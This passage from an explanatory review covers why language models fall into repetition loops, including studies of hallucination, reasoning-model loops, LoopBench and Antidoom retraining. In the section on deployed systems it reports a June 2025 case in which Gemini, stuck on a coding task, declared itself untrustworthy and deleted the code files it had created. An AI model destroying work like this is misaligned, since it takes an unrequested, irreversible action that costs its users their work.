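Comparisons across model families show less benefit from size. Llama 2 7B, a base model, is roughly sixty times the size of the small GPT-2, but their rep-2 scores on Wikipedia passages were almost the same, at 47.8% and 47.1% respectively. The comparison is rough because the small GPT-2 had been trained only on Wikipedia and the two models received their prompts in different formats.

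ChatGPT rarely looped even in 2023, possibly because of its instruction training. Li and colleagues tested this explanation by training Llama 2 7B further on three datasets of instructions and answers. The first was Alpaca, a widely used set of varied instructions, the second was 50,000 Wikipedia sentences rewritten in this format, and the third combined the two. The researchers then tested each model on Wikipedia passages in the same format, using greedy decoding.

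| Further training of Llama 2 7B | Rep-2 of the training data | Rep-2 of the output | Rep-4 of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.8% | 38.5% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 15.1% | 8.9% |
| Alpaca and Wikipedia | 9.7% | 41.6% | 32.3% |
| Wikipedia | 10.3% | 54.1% | 36.8% |

Training on Alpaca cut rep-2 by more than two thirds, while training on the Wikipedia data raised it. Both datasets used the instruction format, so the format can't be what reduces repetition. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to Alpaca's lower rate of repetition.

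That explanation fits their other results, but this experiment doesn't isolate it. Alpaca's answers are also mostly short, and a model that learns to stop early has less opportunity to repeat itself. The test passages came from Wikipedia too, so two of the three datasets included practice at the test task of continuing an encyclopedia article. Still, the results from the combined dataset show that instruction training that includes many ordinary instructions can leave a model almost as repetitive as before.

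### Data or network

These experiments are part of a dispute about why models repeat themselves. One explanation is that their training data contains repetition. The other is that the trained network itself causes it, particularly through copying circuits such as the induction heads described above and the attention heads that Mahaut and Franzon measured.

The two accounts can be reconciled, because a network learns its copying circuits from data, and copying is only worth learning if the data contains repetition. Repetition dropout could support either account, since it leaves the training text unchanged but restricts what the network can look back at. Its success shows that a model needs to see repeated words to develop a strong tendency to loop, and that tendency may well come from a copying circuit.

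Differences between models with the same training data are harder to explain by the data account. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, compared 17 existing models. The test gives a model two random tokens, adds its most probable next token, drops the oldest of the three and repeats, so the model never sees more than two tokens. The measure is the share of 96 random starts that end with a single token repeating forever.

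Pythia and GPT-Neo are families of transformers trained on the same text collection, the Pile. In Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters, between 37% and 80% of the starts ended in a repeating token. In GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, at most 5% did. Models of similar size also differed, with 43% for Pythia-160M and 5% for GPT-Neo-125M. Most models in both families tended to reach the same token, a line break, but the Pythia models kept repeating it while the GPT-Neo models went on to other tokens.

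Training text and size together therefore don't determine the result. The families also differ in tokenizer, training schedule and other details, and Vera Zúñiga doesn't identify which of these is responsible. The study is an unreviewed comparison by one author, and its test is very different from normal use, since nine tokens of preceding text can completely change a model's result. It also can't refute the experiments of Li and colleagues, who changed the training and observed the effect, because data can influence how much a given kind of model repeats without being the only influence.

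### What replaces the repetition

A lower rep-2 score shows that a model repeats less, but not what it writes instead. Ivgi and colleagues designed an experiment that could show this, using 95 questions whose answers are short lists of well-known facts, such as the colours of the Olympic rings. Each list had at most 15 correct items, but the prompt introduced a list of 25 and began the numbering, so a model that continued the list had to run out of correct answers.

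They gave these prompts to models from the Pythia, OLMo and Llama families, mostly with greedy decoding, and labelled each item as correct, invented (usually called a hallucination) or repeated. An item counted as correct or invented only at its first appearance, and as repeated after that. In one list of planets, for example, the model named the eight planets, then five smaller bodies in the solar system (Pluto, Ceres, Pallas, Vesta and Juno), and filled the remaining 12 places by naming some of those smaller bodies again. That list had 8 correct items, 5 invented items and 12 repeats.

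Small Pythia models gave few correct answers and many repeats, while larger ones gave more correct answers, fewer repeats and more invented answers. The same pattern appeared in OLMo and Llama 2, and on 100 questions from another dataset. Longer training had a similar effect at a fixed size. After training on 2 to 4 billion tokens, Pythia-6.9B mostly repeated itself. With further training, it repeated itself less and gave more correct answers, but also more invented ones.

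Instruction training usually shifted models in the same direction. The effect was modest in Dolly, an instruction-trained version of Pythia, and stronger in OLMo and Llama, which had more extensive instruction training.

Ivgi and colleagues conclude that fallback behaviours can be ordered from simple to complex. The simplest is repeating a statement word for word. Next is degenerate text in a narrower sense, such as restating earlier facts in new words or filling in a fixed pattern with new names. The most complex is inventing a plausible fact. Stronger models tend to rely on the more complex behaviours. The lists measure only the first and last of these three behaviours, because variations on a pattern are hard to count as separate items.

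Changing the decoding settings can produce the same trade-off without changing the model. When the researchers raised the temperature of Pythia-12B, it repeated itself less but invented more and gave fewer correct answers. Suppose the first token of a correct answer has a probability of 0.51. Greedy decoding always chooses it, but sampling at a temperature of 1 misses it almost half the time. A setting that prevents loops in a story may therefore add errors to a list of facts.

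### Larger models also know more

Larger models may invent more partly because they say more, including more correct answers. In one version of the experiment, Ivgi and colleagues removed the number 25 from the prompt, so that nothing forced a model to continue past the last correct answer. As the Pythia models grew, the average number of repeats per list fell from 16.4 to 9.7, while inventions rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Inventions therefore replaced at most about half of the lost repeats, and the rest gave way to correct answers or to lists that ended or broke off.

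To separate knowledge from fallback behaviour, the researchers also replaced the subjects of 100 real questions with fictitious ones, asking for example about manga by an artist who doesn't exist. These questions have no correct answers, so a larger model can't do better by knowing more, and the best response is to say that the subject is unknown or to stop. But the share of invented answers rose from about 15% in Pythia models with fewer than a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones, while the share of repeats fell.

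Larger models can still give fewer false answers overall, because they lack an answer less often. Suppose a small model can't answer 60 of 100 questions and invents answers to 15% of those, giving 9 false answers. A larger model that can't answer 20 of the questions but invents answers to 30% of those gives only 6. At these rates, the larger model gives more false answers only if it lacks answers to more than half as many questions as the small one. But people may ask a better model harder questions, which would offset some of the gain.

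Evidence on biographies is similarly mixed. Ivgi and colleagues had Pythia models, sampled at a temperature of 0.5, write about people of varying fame, then used ChatGPT to split the texts into claims and check them against Wikipedia. For the least known people, larger models made more claims and invented more of them. But Sewon Min and colleagues, who devised this method of checking, had earlier found that larger models within a family were generally more accurate.

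Repeated items are easier to spot than invented ones. A reader can see at once that a list names Vesta four times, but has to look up an unfamiliar title to learn that it doesn't exist. If a model replaces ten repeats with five correct answers and five inventions, its list becomes more informative but harder to trust.

### Stopping instead

A model that has run out of facts can end its answer instead of repeating itself or inventing more. Base models are poor at this because they learn from long sequences of fixed length and rarely produce the token that ends a text. Instruction training provides many examples of answers that end, from which a model can learn to stop.

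After instruction training, Llama 3 70B often ended the list early or changed the subject, so it gave fewer correct answers, fewer repeats and fewer inventions. It seems to have learned to do this better than the other models, and it was the one exception to the usual shift from repetition to invention. However, inventions made up a slightly larger share of the items it did give.

Ivgi and colleagues also tried prompting models to stop. They showed base models three short lists that ended once the correct answers ran out. Pythia and OLMo stopped only slightly more often and still invented over seven items per list on average. Llama 2 and Llama 3 stopped much more often, although the share of invented items still increased with size. The researchers told instruction-trained models to give only facts they were sure of and to stop when they could recall no more, but nearly all invented more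 than without this instruction.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models tend to guess because training and testing reward it. Many tests give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points more on average than admitting ignorance. Repeating an earlier answer also earns nothing, so developers who select models by such scores would favour those that guess over those that repeat themselves or admit ignorance.

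This can't be the whole explanation for the Pythia results, because the shift towards invention appeared in base models that had never been trained for test scores. Kalai and colleagues argue separately that a base model will produce some false statements if it can't distinguish them from true ones. A larger model may also be better at producing new names that fit the pattern of a list, whether or not they are correct.

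A model can also identify the right response and still fail to stop. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) documents a case in which NVIDIA's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 received a meaningless string of characters, wrote that it should ask for clarification, and then analysed the string for another 19,500 tokens until it reached the token limit.

### The order reverses within one answer

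Stronger models repeat less and invent more, but within a single long answer a model moves from invention to repetition. The list of planets began with correct answers, continued with invented ones and ended with repeats. Ivgi and colleagues found this order in all the models they analysed, on both sets of real list questions and with both sampling and greedy decoding. The order of items differed from random orders by far more than chance could explain.

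Part of this order follows from the labels, since an item can count as repeated only after it has appeared once, but they don't require correct answers to come before invented ones. A natural explanation is that the model gives its best-supported answers first, then less likely ones that still fit the question, and finally repeats items already in the list, which have become probable because the model tends to copy earlier text.

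Longer prose degrades more gradually. In a biography of the actress Elsa Pataky, Llama 3 8B began with mostly correct statements about her films and family, then invented a first film role and two older brothers. It then restated earlier facts in slightly different words and finally repeated whole sentences. To measure this decline, the researchers divided the number of distinct tokens in a text by its length. Wikipedia biographies of up to 512 tokens typically scored between 0.7 and 0.8. Weaker models' scores fell below 0.5 after about 150 tokens, while stronger models' scores fell more slowly.

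A short test can therefore miss repetition in a strong model. If a small model begins to loop after 100 tokens and a large one after 1,000, a test that stops at 500 will show loops only in the small model. Users would still see the large model loop in longer answers.

### Newer model families

More recent comparisons show a less consistent effect of size. Weidmann and colleagues measured how often instruction-trained models extended a repeat of at least four tokens, with unmodified sampling and no penalties. The rate was 5.7% for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 14.7% for Qwen2.5-7B and 13.0% for Qwen2.5-14B. The smallest model repeated least, the opposite of what the OPT and Pythia results would suggest.

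This may be partly because some prompts asked for exact copies, recurring labels or tables, where a more capable model might repeat more because it follows instructions better. The answers were also limited to 256 tokens, so the measurements miss loops that begin later. Weidmann and colleagues also tested Llama-3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B and report that repetition declined at this scale but was far from gone. They ran both models in a compressed 4-bit form, which can make repetition worse, so the full models may repeat less.

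Repetition can also differ widely between model families. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* tested 16 models with 3 to 671 billion parameters, and the Qwen models produced degenerate text more than five times as often as the DeepSeek models. Once such text began, it continued to the 4,096-token limit in more than 96% of cases. The family averages combine differences in size, training data and post-training, so they don't show which of these made DeepSeek's models less repetitive. They also measure only repetition, not whether the less repetitive models wrote something true.

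## Why reasoning models loop

Loops became common again when developers began training models to reason at length. To measure them, Pipis and colleagues gave nine open reasoning models the 60 problems of the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests. They used six temperatures from 0 to 1, collected 20 answers per problem at each temperature, allowed up to 30,000 tokens per answer and applied no repetition penalty. All nine models looped at low temperatures and looped less as the temperature rose. These are some of the loop rates under greedy decoding:

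| Model family | Teacher | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 or 8 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | DeepSeek-R1 | 76% | 49% | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama | DeepSeek-R1 | – | 54% | – |
| OpenThinker3 | QwQ-32B | 30% | 10% | – |
| QwQ | – | – | – | 4% |

Greedy decoding gives much the same answer each time, so 20 answers to a problem carry little more information than one. Each model's rate is therefore effectively based on about 60 cases. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap like 30% versus 4%, but it could explain differences of a few points.

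### Size, distillation and difficulty

Within each family, larger models looped less. Pipis and colleagues found the same on the GPQA science questions. Other factors matter too. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped about five times as often as OpenThinker3-7B, though the two are about the same size and both learned from a larger model's reasoning. Reinforcement learning made little difference in the one case where the researchers could check it. Phi-4-reasoning looped in 43% of answers, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, which had a light round of reinforcement learning, looped in 45%.

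The main evidence for Pipis and colleagues' explanation is that OpenThinker3-1.5B loops more often than its teacher, QwQ-32B. A student that reproduced its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop just as often, so the extra loops must come from errors in what the student learned. This doesn't show that distillation is worse than other training. QwQ-32B is the only teacher in the study and is much larger than its students, so a small model trained differently might loop just as much.

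Models also looped more often on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the 15 problems in each of the four contests by how often a model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, then compared the five hardest with the five easiest. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of the hard problems and 13% of the easy ones. The researchers conjecture that a model of any size may loop if a problem is hard enough.

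Only the two Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems than on hard ones. They often found the answer, began to present it, and then repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text" indefinitely. They started presenting an answer more often on easy problems, so they had more chances to get stuck there.

### When the useful step is hard to learn

Chains of reasoning contain many steps that lead back to an earlier point, such as restating a fact, checking a result or starting again. These steps look much the same in every problem, so they are much easier to learn than the step that advances a proof, which is different each time. Pipis and colleagues argue that this difference in difficulty can cause loops even if the teacher nearly always makes progress.

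Suppose the teacher faces five equally common situations, each with its own useful step, A to E. In each situation, it takes the useful step with probability 0.7 and restates a fact with probability 0.3. The student can't tell the situations apart, so it must give the same probabilities in all of them. Across these situations in the training data, the teacher restates a fact 30% of the time and takes each useful step 14% of the time (0.7 / 5).

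| | Restate the fact | The useful step for this situation | Each of the other four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Student | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Next-token training leads the student to these averages. If p is the probability of the easy step and n the number of useful steps the student can't distinguish, the training loss is

−p log q₀ − ((1 − p) / n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ),

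where q₀ is the probability the student gives the easy step and q₁ to qₙ are those it gives the useful ones. The loss is smallest when q₀ = p and each of the others is (1 − p) / n. With the numbers above, the minimum is 1.74. A student that bet on step A, giving it 0.66 and the other four 0.01 each, would have a loss of 3.00, because it would be badly wrong in four situations out of five.

Greedy decoding with the teacher's probabilities takes the useful step. With the student's, it restates the fact, because restating has a probability of 0.30, while the 0.70 probability of moving forward is split among five options at 0.14 each. The student is then in almost the same position as before and restates the fact again. With p at 0.3, three indistinguishable steps are enough to cause this loop.

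Pipis and colleagues tested the idea on a small artificial task. Each problem describes a map in which a start point leads to a hub with five branches, one of which leads to a goal. The model must write a route from start to goal. In the training examples, the route moves towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each point and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. The only hard decision is which branch to take at the hub.

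The researchers trained a transformer with 85 million parameters on two million such examples. Under greedy decoding, it often went back and forth between the start and the hub, and it reached the goal only 5% of the time, compared with 20% expected from choosing a branch at random. When the branches were shorter, the model learned to choose the right one and the loops disappeared. The model was large enough to represent the solution to the harder task too, but did not learn it. In a separate experiment, the researchers produced the same kind of loop by making the model too small, which may help explain why small reasoning models loop more.

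The mathematical result covers an extreme case, in which the student can't distinguish the useful steps at all. It is harder to establish that real models loop for this reason, but an experiment on the AIME problem about pairs of letters supports this explanation. The researchers cut OpenThinker3-1.5B's answer just before its final loop and had its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there. In five greedy attempts, QwQ-32B never looped and sometimes reached the correct answer, while OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in all five of its own. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at a temperature of 0.7. GPT-5 judged that 34 of QwQ-32B's continuations and 1 of OpenThinker3-1.5B's contained at least one of the key ideas in the solution.

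### Repeating the same mistake

A model can also loop when no step is especially hard. In a second version of the map task, the training examples choose a branch at random, follow it to the end, and return to the start if the goal isn't there. A model that learned this perfectly would give each of the five branches a probability of 0.2 at every visit to the hub. The trained model's probabilities were off by up to about 0.05.

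Greedy decoding always follows the top-ranked branch, however small its lead. The model's errors persisted from one visit to the next, so the same branch ranked first at 80% of consecutive pairs of visits, compared with about 20% if the errors had been independent. The model therefore kept following the same wrong branch, 12 times on average, and found the goal in only 44% of cases. If the errors had changed between visits, different branches would have ranked first and the model would eventually have found the goal.

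Copying from earlier text doesn't fully explain this, because the second-ranked branch also stayed the same in 60% of consecutive pairs of visits, even though greedy decoding never chose it. Pipis and colleagues conclude that transformers tend to make similar errors when they return to a similar decision, and call these temporally correlated errors.

Together, hard decisions and persistent errors can make a model more likely to pick a branch after that branch has failed. A third version has ten branches. The training examples take the right one with probability 0.5 and four of the wrong ones with probability 0.125 each. Suppose the student can't tell the branches apart until it has tried one. After a failed attempt, it can recognize that branch from the text as one of the four wrong ones the teacher sometimes takes, so it gives that branch a probability of 0.125. It divides the remaining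 0.875 evenly among the other nine, which get about 0.097 each. Greedy decoding picks the most probable branch, which is the one that just failed. The trained model behaved much like this and found the goal in only 15% of cases.

OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on the AIME problem where it kept reaching the same contradiction. The problem asks how many arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 are divisible by 22. When QwQ-32B took over at the first contradiction, it found the mistake immediately in all five attempts, whereas the student, OpenThinker3-1.5B, repeated the mistake two or three more times before noticing it.

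Later in the same answer, the student got stuck listing sets of three digits that add up to 17. QwQ-32B, a stronger model, took over at that point and also looped in all five greedy attempts. It had to continue from text that already repeated the same errors many times. A model's loop rate therefore depends partly on the quality of the text that precedes the difficult point.

Once a loop has started, the self-reinforcement described earlier makes it harder to leave. A small amount of training data may be enough to cause this. In the first map task, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training example in a thousand with a route that went back and forth endlessly between the start and the hub. At a temperature of 0.2, the average number of returns to the start rose from 6 to 34. The model trained on the altered data began its routes normally, but once a loop had lasted for a while, the model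 was almost certain to continue it.

### Why temperature is only a partial remedy

Raising the temperature helps a model leave a loop but doesn't correct its probabilities. How much it helps depends on how wrong those probabilities are. In the task with equally likely branches, the errors were small, and the model found the goal in about 99% of cases at positive temperatures. At a temperature of 1, its routes were the same length as a perfect student's.

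The errors were larger in the first task, where the right branch was hard to learn. The researchers also trained a model on a version in which the examples sometimes tried a wrong branch. A perfect student of these examples takes the right branch with probability 0.5 at each visit to the hub, so it needs two visits on average. A student that can't tell the branches apart takes it with probability 0.14 and needs about seven. At a temperature of 1, the trained model's routes were 2.7 times as long as a perfect student's. It reached the goal before running out of space in 72% of cases, while a perfect student nearly always reached it.

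(These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. A reader had found a fault in the code for the map tasks, so Pipis and colleagues retrained the models. The main conclusions stayed the same, and the fault didn't affect the AIME results.)

Real models show the same pattern. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 students rarely looped but still wrote longer answers than QwQ-32B. A model can therefore have a low loop rate at the recommended temperature and still explore a problem at length instead of solving it directly.

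Changes to the training data might do more. In the training examples for the task with equally likely branches, Pipis and colleagues lowered by 0.1 the probability of each branch that had already been tried. The model trained on these examples never repeated a branch under greedy decoding and always found the goal. They also suggest adding short hints to a teacher's reasoning wherever the next step is hard for the student to predict, but they haven't tested this on a real reasoning model.

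### A benchmark designed to cause loops

*Circular Reasoning* reaches a different conclusion about size. It introduces LoopBench, a set of 700 problems generated with GPT-5 to provoke loops. Three of its seven problem types require long calculations, such as finding a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four require long chains of logic, such as working out who is lying or solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between rods. The instructions require the model to write out every step.

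The benchmark distinguishes two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, a repeating sequence of digits fills more than 500 tokens. In a statement loop, the same group of sentences recurs more than a set number of times. The open models below ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a repetition penalty of 1.1, and the commercial ones at their default settings.

| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops | Total |
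|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 17% | 45% | 62% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 19% | 37% | 56% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 14% | 36% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 19% | 10% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22% | 5% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26% | 4% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (no reasoning training) | 25% | 1% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | 5% | 0.3% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, without | 7% | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 4% | 0.3% | 5% |
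| Claude Opus 4.1, without | 7% | 0% | 7% |

Statement loops occur mainly in open reasoning models. They are rare in instruction-trained models like Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and in the commercial models, while numerical loops occur in every group. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, had the lowest totals of all the models at these settings. The other four commercial systems had totals of 8% to 23%. *Circular Reasoning* reports in its text that most of these systems exceed 15% for numerical loops alone, but only four of their eight configurations do so in its table.

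Statement loops tend to start after the model gets stuck on a problem. It writes more and more sentences that begin with "But" or "Wait" and rephrases the same ideas before it repeats itself exactly. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognize this stage from the model's internal activations. Across eight models, the classifier flagged 64% to 76% of statement loops, on average more than 1,300 tokens before exact repetition began. It also flagged 24% to 34% of normal answers, which is too many for a system that would interrupt the model at every warning.

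### Loops that may not be failures

Some of LoopBench's numerical loops may be correct answers. The 500-token threshold is based on the assumption that no problem requires more than 500 digits, but one published example requires the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. That root is exactly 9,999, so the correct expansion is 700 zeros. This answer would count as a loop for models that use one token per digit, but could stay below the threshold for models that put up to three digits in a token. The problem also requires every step to be shown, and the steps are all the same once the remainder is zero, so a careful answer might count as a statement loop too.

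Other cases are clearly failures. One problem asks for the first 250 decimal places of 1/193. These digits recur after 192 places, so a correct answer repeats only 58 of them. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash instead repeated a wrong cycle of about 50 digits endlessly. On another problem, models repeated digits in the square root of 484,967, which is irrational, so its decimals never settle into a repeating cycle. *Circular Reasoning* doesn't report how many numerical loops were correct and how many were incorrect, so its results don't show how much the correct ones raise the totals.

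Some of the logic problems have no solution. In one, the task is to find a path through a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9). Each move changes one coordinate by 1, and apart from the start and the goal, the path must avoid every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3. The sum starts at 0, ends at 36 and changes by 1 with each move, so every path must pass through a forbidden point where the sum is 3.

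Phi-4-reasoning-plus looped on another impossible problem, which involves placing numbers on the 16 corners of a four-dimensional cube. Each pair of opposite corners must add up to 34, so the eight pairs total 272. But each of the cube's eight faces must add up to 68, and two opposite faces together contain all 16 corners, so the total must also be 136.

A puzzle about twelve people who may be lying has two valid solutions. Qwen3-32B found both, but wrote that such puzzles typically have only one, so it must have made a mistake. It repeated this conclusion until it ran out of tokens. A better model would avoid such loops by identifying the problem as faulty and ending its answer. This ability differs from solving hard problems and may not improve with model size in the same way.

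### Why the studies disagree about size

Pipis and colleagues found that larger models loop less, while *Circular Reasoning* reports no significant correlation between looping and size. Their data conflict less than these conclusions suggest. Both studies tested R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, and in both the larger model's loop rate was 12 points lower (37% versus 49% in Pipis and colleagues' study, and 50% versus 62% in *Circular Reasoning*).

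The conclusions differ partly because the studies compared different models. Pipis and colleagues compared models within a family and found the largest drop in looping between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The LoopBench tests don't cover that range, because their smallest reasoning model has 7 billion. *Circular Reasoning* also considers all families together, and they differ widely. Its three reasoning models with 8 billion parameters have looping totals of 15%, 29% and 41%. The model with the 15% total is a distilled version of Qwen3-8B that looped about half as often as Qwen3-8B itself, so distillation doesn't always make looping worse.

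The choice of tasks matters even more. As Qwen3 models increased in size, statement loops became rarer and numerical loops more common, while the total barely changed. Numerical loops also increased from the 8-billion-parameter model to the 32-billion-parameter model at temperatures of 0.1 and 1. Larger models may get further through a long calculation and so reach the point where digits recur, but they may also fail more often on long strings of digits. AIME problems seldom require such strings, so the first study could hardly have found this effect.

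Decoding and sampling add to the difference. Pipis and colleagues used no repetition penalty in their greedy runs, whereas LoopBench applied one to every open model, even at the lowest temperature. LoopBench also tested models on AIME 2025, but that contest has only 30 problems, and each model apparently answered each problem once, since all the rates are multiples of 3.3%. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Qwen-32B each looped on two problems. With so few cases, even a considerable effect of model size could go unnoticed.

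The different definitions of a loop probably matter less here, because a long run of recurring digits would usually also meet Pipis and colleagues' criterion if the cycle is short enough to repeat 20 times. But both criteria require nearly exact repetition, so neither study measures how often a model repeats a failed argument in new words. In these studies, larger models were less likely than smaller ones in the same family to repeat sentences in their reasoning, but no less likely to get stuck repeating digits.

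### Retraining the token that opens a loop

If a loop begins with one badly chosen token, developers might prevent it by changing the model's probabilities at that point only. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) describes such a method, called Antidoom. Liquid AI develops small language models, and most of the evidence for the method comes from the company itself.

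The procedure starts by running the model at a low temperature on prompts that tend to cause loops. A program searches the answers for passages that occur at least four times in a row and cover at least 60 characters. It then finds the first token of the first repeat, where the model could still have written something new. In an early version of Liquid AI's LFM2.5-2.6B, the most common of these tokens were "the", "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But", which together started about a quarter of the loops.

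The program then looks up which other tokens had a high probability at that position and keeps up to 20 plausible ones. Training raises their scores relative to the token that started the loop and keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values. Using many alternatives avoids replacing one overused word with another. The developers also limit how often common tokens like "Wait" appear as the rejected choice, because such words are needed when there is good reason to change course.

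In Liquid AI's tests, the loop rate of an early version of LFM2.5-2.6B fell from 10.2% to 1.4%. For Qwen3.5-4B, a model from another developer, it fell from 22.9% to 1% under greedy decoding. Liquid AI usually stops training when the alternatives beat the rejected token in 35% of the examples, because longer training tended to make the models worse and often created new loops. Even a successful round can expose other tokens that start loops, so the company sometimes repeats the whole procedure.

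Test scores rose in both models, and Liquid AI attributes the improvement in its own model entirely to the reduction in looping. This is plausible because the training data contain no solutions to copy, and every alternative is a single token that was already likely under the model. But the training could also have improved scores in other ways, for instance by shortening answers so that more fit within the limit. A stronger test would take the problems on which the model used to loop and count how many it now solves.

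Before the training, the early LFM2.5-2.6B scored higher at higher temperatures, where loops were rarer. Afterwards, both models scored best close to greedy decoding and worse near a temperature of 1. Liquid AI infers that high temperatures may seem to help reasoning models mainly because they prevent loops. In the worked example above, lowering the probability of restating the fact from 0.30 to below 0.14 would make greedy decoding choose another step. The student would still have to guess among five steps, though, so a large gain in scores suggests that real models often give the useful step a higher probability than the others.

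### Do loops hide ability?

No exact replication of Antidoom seems to have appeared. The closest is *qwen35-9b-antidoom-qlora* (2026), in which jiguack, a user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, applied the method to a compressed 4-bit version of Qwen3.5-9B. The test used 153 MATH-500 problems held out from training and allowed up to 32,000 tokens per answer.

| | Loop rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
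| Before retraining | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| After retraining | 34.0% | 86.9% |
| After retraining, with a repetition penalty of 1.1 | 16.3% | 85.0% |

The retrained model solved 25 problems that the original had failed and failed 3 that the original had solved. Its answers were about half as long. These results support the claim that loops had prevented the model from solving some problems it was able to solve, although the loop rate fell much less than in Liquid AI's tests. Adding a repetition penalty then halved the remaining loops without raising accuracy, so those loops probably prevented few correct answers, unless the penalty also caused errors that offset the gains.

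These are one person's unreviewed results, and jiguack has already withdrawn some earlier ones after finding that 70 of the 100 original test problems had supplied training data. Two training runs with the same settings differed by 6 points in accuracy, so the exact size of the 14.4-point gain is uncertain, although it is larger than that difference.

Loops can also occur without lowering a score. In 18 of the 153 problems, the original model gave the correct answer and then kept rechecking it until it reached the token limit, once repeating the same 228-word cycle 71 times. The test counted these answers as correct, but the loops still used computing time, and a user would have had to wait for the model to reach the limit or stop it by hand.

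Another experiment shows more directly that a looping model has sometimes reasoned far enough to answer correctly and has only failed to stop. jiguack gave the original model 49 AIME problems. When the model ran out of space for reasoning, the software inserted the opening words of a final answer and left the model to fill in the number. Accuracy rose from 55.1% to 71.4%, and no correct answer became wrong. Of the 22 answers that had failed to finish, 8 were now correct, and most of the other 14 gave a wrong number.

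The LoopBench researchers tried something similar by interrupting statement loops with an instruction to conclude and answer. Depending on the model, reasoning finished within 4,000 tokens in 58% to 82% of the interrupted responses. *Circular Reasoning* measures only whether the models finished, not whether their answers were correct.

When a model lacks the knowledge it needs, removing its loops can't produce a correct answer. *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (2026) examines how small edits to a model's internal units can suppress exact repetition. In models with 26 and 31 billion parameters, the edits made exact loops rarer on difficult factual questions, but the models often corrected themselves endlessly instead. In one answer, a model spent thousands of tokens on the title of a single television episode. It wrote "I am looping. Let me just list the titles correctly",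 then kept revising the title.

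## Degenerate output in deployed systems

Researchers running an experiment know which model, settings and software produced the text, but users of a commercial chatbot see only the text. If it repeats itself or turns into nonsense, the cause may be a model fault, in which the software works as intended but the model's probabilities lead to bad text. It may also be a serving fault, an error in the software or hardware that runs the model. For example, the system may miscalculate the probabilities or pick a token to which the model gave almost no probability.

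Running the same model with the same settings on a system known to work shows whether a fault lies in the model or in the serving system. If the fault persists, it lies in the model. Outsiders can rarely run this test on a commercial model, so they depend on what the company publishes. The distinction matters because a serving fault can garble any model's answers, so only model faults bear on whether more capable models produce less degenerate output.

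### Gemini in coding tools

Ginart and colleagues, who proposed the LZ penalty, published a screenshot of Gemini 2.5 Pro stuck in a repetition loop in Cursor, a code editor in which a model can work through a task in many steps. They describe such loops as uncommon in leading commercial services, but one screenshot isn't enough to estimate how often they occur.

Other Gemini loops from the summer of 2025 became famous for their wording. Engadget's *Google is fixing a bug that causes Gemini to keep calling itself a 'failure'* (2025) describes a June case in which the model wrote that it was a fool and could no longer be trusted, then deleted the code files it had created. Soon afterwards, a Reddit user left Gemini running in Cursor to build a compiler. Gemini failed to fix a bug, wrote that it was "cautiously optimistic" about its next attempt, and failed again. According to PC Gamer (2025),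 it then called itself a disgrace to its profession, its family, its species, the planet and eventually "all possible and impossible universes", before writing "I am a disgrace" 86 times.

This is much like the statement loops in the LoopBench tests. Gemini got stuck on the bug, repeated one sentence pattern with different last words, and then repeated the same sentence unchanged.

Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, wrote on 7 August 2025 that this was "an annoying infinite looping bug" and that Google was working on a fix. Google DeepMind told the news site Ars Technica that the bug affected less than 1% of Gemini traffic and that Google had already released updates addressing it, according to Windows Central's *Google's Gemini AI had a full-on meltdown while coding*.

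Neither statement specifies whether the bug was in the model or in the software around it. The text suggests a model fault because its sentences were grammatical and followed from the failed task, whereas the confirmed serving faults described below produced nonexistent words or stray foreign characters. The coding tool may still have contributed, for example by letting the model continue after many failed attempts.

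An overall rate of "less than 1 percent" is also compatible with frequent loops in some kinds of work. If long coding sessions make up 2% of traffic and one in five of them loops, only 0.4% of all traffic is affected, but programmers who run long sessions would see the problem often.

Similar reports continued with later models. In *Gemini 3.5 Flash (Medium), Antigravity 2.0 consistent errors and doom loops*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity shared a log in which the model confirmed in more than a dozen consecutive entries that it was working in the right folder. The entries had headings such as "Obsessing Over CWD" (current working directory). In one, the model suggested that the repetition might be excessive, then resumed it in the next entries.

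The cause of this loop is unclear. The user had seen such loops only since upgrading to version 2.0 of Antigravity, and believed that the same model had worked well before, which suggests that the tool is at fault. But the new version may also give the model different instructions, which could trigger an existing tendency to loop.

### Models that read documents

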